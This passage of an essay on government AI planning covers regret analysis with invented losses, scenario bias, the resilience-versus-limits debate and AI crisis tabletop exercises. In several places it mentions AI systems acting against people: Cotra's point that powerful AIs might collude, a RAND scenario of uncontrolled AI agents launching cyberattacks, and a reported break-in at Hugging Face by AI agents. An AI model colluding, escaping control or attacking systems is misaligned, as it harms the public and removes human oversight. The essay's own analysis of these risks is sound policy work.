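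The advice on workers is harder to follow than it looks. A government that waits for job losses before it designs a retraining programme will be years late, because the programme needs new laws, money and administrators. It has to set up the programme beforehand and delay only the launch. Even then, retraining will do little good if AI takes over many kinds of office work so quickly that no comparable jobs replace the ones lost.

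Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for abandoning plans that assume slow progress. One is AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and the other is AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they warn against making the response automatic. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered benchmarks that were meant to stay difficult for years, and no single result changed policy dramatically. Experts also disagree about what such results mean. A ministry could instead give officials, say, 30 days after a trigger is met to change the plan or publish their reasons for keeping it.

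### Waiting, adopting steadily or rushing

Suppose the ministry can wait, adopt AI steadily while testing each step, or rush. In the "slow spread" future, AI improves and spreads slowly. In the other two futures it improves quickly, but institutions may still be slow to take it up. These invented losses, in millions of dollars, include both the cost of errors and the cost of delay:

| | Slow spread | Fast capability, slow spread | Fast capability and spread |
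|---|---|---|---|
| Steady adoption | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Waiting | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Rushing | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Waiting costs 8 in the middle column because fraudsters can use the new models against an office that has no experience of them.

An option's *regret* in a given future is its loss minus the smallest loss the ministry could have had in that future. For example, if AI spreads slowly, steady adoption has a loss of 3 and waiting would have had a loss of 1, so the regret of steady adoption is 2.

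| | Slow spread | Fast capability, slow spread | Fast capability and spread | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady adoption | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Waiting | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Rushing | 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

A planner who wants to keep the largest regret small chooses steady adoption, because it is never far from the best option, even though it is the best in only one future. Vaintrob also recommends steady adoption for the US government.

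This method ignores probabilities. If *p* is the probability of slow spread and the two fast futures are equally likely, the expected losses are

*steady adoption: 3p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 2p*

*waiting: p + 9(1 − p) = 9 − 8p*

*rushing: 6p + 5.5(1 − p) = 5.5 + 0.5p*

Waiting has the lowest expected loss only if *p* is above two-thirds, and rushing never does. For rushing to have the lowest expected loss, the future in which both are fast would need a probability above two-thirds by itself, and above three-quarters if slow spread were the only alternative.

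Even if the ministry is certain that AI will spread slowly, and so rules out the future in the last column, waiting beats steady adoption only when the first future is more than two-thirds likely. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capability grows fast, so their thesis doesn't justify waiting.

The same numbers can be used to calculate the value of a good trigger. If *p* is one half, steady adoption has the lowest expected loss, 4. If the ministry could learn in advance whether capability would grow fast, it would adopt steadily if so and wait if not, and its expected loss would fall to 3. Learning only whether AI would spread fast would reduce the expected loss less, to 3.75. With these losses, the ministry should pay much more for tests of capability than for adoption surveys, though different losses could reverse that.

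### Whether planners choose scenarios to suit themselves

Whoever chooses the scenarios can often determine the recommendation. Suppose a sceptical official adds a fourth future, in which today's systems share a hidden flaw and early adopters have to reopen thousands of cases. In that future, the loss is 9 for steady adoption, 2 for waiting and 12 for rushing, so the regrets are 7, 0 and 10. Across all four futures, the largest regret is now 7 for steady adoption, 5 for waiting and 10 for rushing, so the ministry should wait. The official has changed the recommendation without showing that the flaw is likely. If the ministry compared expected losses instead, adding the new future with a probability of 1% would hardly change them.

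Designers sometimes admit to choosing scenarios for their effect. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI, technology advances faster than the designers expected when they wrote the rules. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* that they wanted players to conclude that progress might be faster than the players had thought. The shorter timescale also kept world politics recognisable. They add that the game's pace proved more accurate than their own estimates. This supports the scenario, but a player who finishes the game more worried has still mainly learned the designers' assumptions.

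CFG's *AI Preparedness*, a report from a European think tank, recommends 20 policies meant to work across five futures, which range from stalled progress to AI that improves itself. Evaluators scored more than 40 proposals on urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance across the scenarios. Each evaluator also voted for ten favourites, so the final list partly reflects their existing preferences.

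CFG also warns against picking only some policies from the list, because they depend on one another. One of the most urgent is a single European framework for capital markets, which CFG rates as politically difficult. Governments often adopt half of what a report recommends, so a policy that works only alongside many others is not very robust.

Planners can reduce these problems by writing the scenarios before anyone proposes a policy, and by letting opponents of the favoured policy add one. They should also publish the scenario that would change their recommendation. Refusing to write scenarios, as Narayanan and Kapoor do for 2035 and beyond, avoids the bias but can introduce another, because officials with no scenarios may assume that the future will resemble the present. Sarma and colleagues warn against planning for whatever future seems most comfortable.

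### Resilience or limits on development

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can shape AI's effects at many points after a developer has built a model. They therefore worry less about the speed of development and want society to build *resilience*, the ability to absorb unexpected harm and adapt to it. They advise institutions to react quickly to unforeseen effects instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction". People who expect a sudden jump in capability have less faith in reacting afterwards and are more willing to limit what developers build or how fast they build it.

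Cotra and Narayanan debated this choice. Narayanan thinks many limits make the world more fragile, because if governments keep capable models out of circulation and the restriction one day fails, the first models to spread will be very powerful and nobody will have practised defending against weaker ones. If weak models spread early, defences can improve alongside them. Cotra answered that this assumes defenders can keep up and that a clear warning will come in time. Powerful AI systems might also work together against people, in which case defenders couldn't rely on one system to stop another.

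She then asked what he would do if a trial showed that AI could guide random high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan would prefer to control the other things they would need, for instance by screening orders for materials. But he accepted that some form of pause could be justified if the evidence was compelling and freely available models weren't already as capable, so his resilience strategy can include a pause. Much of the dispute is about what evidence should trigger one and whether that evidence would arrive early enough to help.

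He also named AI starting to help attackers more than defenders as a possible trigger. To measure this, he wants regular contests like the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which automated systems attacked and defended computers without human help. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended that contest in 2016. In 2025 Narayanan saw no evidence that the balance was shifting towards attackers. Mythos's skill at finding security flaws is a good reason to measure the balance again.

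Cotra wondered whether governments should restrict openly published models in advance, so that they could stop dangerous ones from spreading later. Narayanan doubted that future risks justified this, and said governments would quickly lose legitimacy if they imposed heavy restrictions because of speculative dangers. He pointed to the backlash against SB 1047, a fairly weak Californian AI safety bill.

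Resilience also suffers if hospitals and other institutions are slow to install defences. Limits on development need only a handful of companies to comply, but rival governments would have to agree on the limits and check that each side kept to them.

Some investment in resilience makes sense at either speed. RAND researchers warn that damaging AI incidents may keep happening as institutions integrate the technology. A country's net gain from AI would then be the benefits minus the harm from accidents and misuse.

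A person's view of how fast change will come doesn't fully determine their strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor say their arguments about economic effects and about safety overlap so little that someone can accept one set and reject the other. For example, a planner could expect hospitals to change slowly and still doubt that people can control a badly aligned AI system. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both sets of arguments, as well as the idea that society shouldn't prepare for risks that aren't immediate enough.

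### Measures that both sides support

At a workshop in July 2025, people from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised not to find any. In November, three of the people behind *AI 2027*, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* contains these proposals:

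- The law should require developers of frontier models to disclose their safety measures. Independent auditors should examine models during and after training, and whistleblowers and outside safety researchers should have better protection.
- Governments should employ people who can evaluate models and follow how AI spreads.
- Nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making.
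- Researchers should keep working on alignment, while everyone treats each AI system as possibly misaligned and limits its power accordingly.
- Useful AI products should spread through the economy, partly because defenders can use them, but without "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible".
- Governments should watch for rapid gains in capability that a company keeps secret.

The two groups agreed on so much partly because they expected similar things in the next few years. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply, and none of them thought it would probably arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* group only barely agreed with this, and Kokotajlo and Lifland have since moved some of their forecasts earlier.

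The two sides still disagree about which protections will be enough later. Narayanan and Kapoor regard alignment as one useful protection among several. *AI 2027* treats it as essential for strong AGI, because it predicts that the other controls will fail against systems much more capable than people. It also leaves open that important decisions could one day be handed to AI, after rigorous proof that this was safe.

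Most of these measures provide information or preserve people's ability to intervene, so they suit a planner who doesn't know which side is right. However, they are less precise than they look. The ban on autonomous control clearly covers nuclear weapons, but it's unclear whether it covers software that refuses housing claims. Both groups also want transparency to be compulsory, whereas the White House accord is voluntary.

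A measure that these two groups agree on can still be expensive or wrong. Both think AI matters a great deal, and neither represents small developers who have to pay for audits.

### What happens when people play out an AI crisis

Planners also test their ideas in tabletop exercises, in which people play ministers or executives responding to an invented crisis. American authorities held one with industry in June 2024. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that more than 50 experts took part in the four-hour exercise, but the organisers kept the scenario secret, as they usually do.

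Intelligence Rising has a longer public record. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams represent two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort, without knowing what the others are doing. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes using dice.

Several patterns recurred. Companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Government policy was slow and mostly reactive. Companies usually sided with their own country, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI. Thefts of models or research secrets were among the most common events. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate.

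These patterns fit the arguments about slow agencies and racing states, but they are weak evidence for them. Few of the players were serving officials. Half of the 38 games for existing groups were for students or people on training courses, and the rest were mostly for think tanks, AI companies and academics. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions, and analysed their own recollections of the games. They filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems, and also note that American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

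RAND runs shorter exercises with more officials. Rich Girven counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes an exercise in which 10 to 16 people play members of the National Security Council for two hours. They first face a huge cyberattack from an unknown source, and in the second turn they learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible.

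Over four runs of the game, the players' preferred responses depended heavily on whom they blamed. Measures that suited an attack by China were incompatible with those that suited a rogue AI. The players wanted faster analysis of AI systems, backups for critical infrastructure and a plan written before the crisis. Nine months after RAND published these results, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, though on a far smaller scale than in the game.

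Another RAND scenario bears on the dispute over whether to limit AI or build resilience to its harms. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. The 119 participants included senior officials. Their recommendations depended partly on whether they preferred to restrict AI models or to focus on people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better detection of outbreaks, which would also help against a natural pandemic.

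The exercises that most closely resembled real cabinets took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model backed by the government, for cyberattacks. Acting against its developer meant admitting that the government had supported a dangerous product. The officials also depended on the developer's account of the risks because they had no reliable way to test the model.

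A rival developer then released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so the government's influence over FlowGPT's developer no longer helped much. Narayanan raised this difficulty about pauses, and the officials encountered it within one session. They also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and later asked for thresholds agreed in advance. Sarma and colleagues are right that such thresholds shouldn't dictate the response, but even an imperfect threshold could have ended that debate sooner.

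No exercise can show how likely its crisis is, because the designers decide that it happens. The designers also influence what players ask for, since people who have just failed to identify an attacker will want better ways of identifying attackers. Repeating a scenario with new players shows whether different groups react alike, but not whether a real cabinet facing voters and lawsuits would do the same. Organisers could learn which requests are really about AI by giving some groups a cyberattack without AI.

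### Whether the models have changed any plans

There seems to be no well-documented case from 2026 of a government or developer changing its plans because of a stated model of how institutions take up AI. Shamir and colleagues list what the officials thought governments should prepare, but report no preparations that followed. The White House changed course on AI safety in 2026, but in response to the Hugging Face break-in rather than to such a model.

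Such a model can also influence planners by persuading them to keep a plan. Narayanan and Kapoor report that AI strategy leads in various industries already thought much as they do, but had begun to doubt themselves because of the hype. They say their essay gave these leads a framework that supported their original approach. This self-reported influence is hard for outsiders to check, because a firm that keeps its plan looks the same whether or not anyone there read the essay.

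When the ministry renews its software contract, it could make this easier to check by recording which prediction it relied on, which option it would otherwise have chosen, and what result would make it reconsider.
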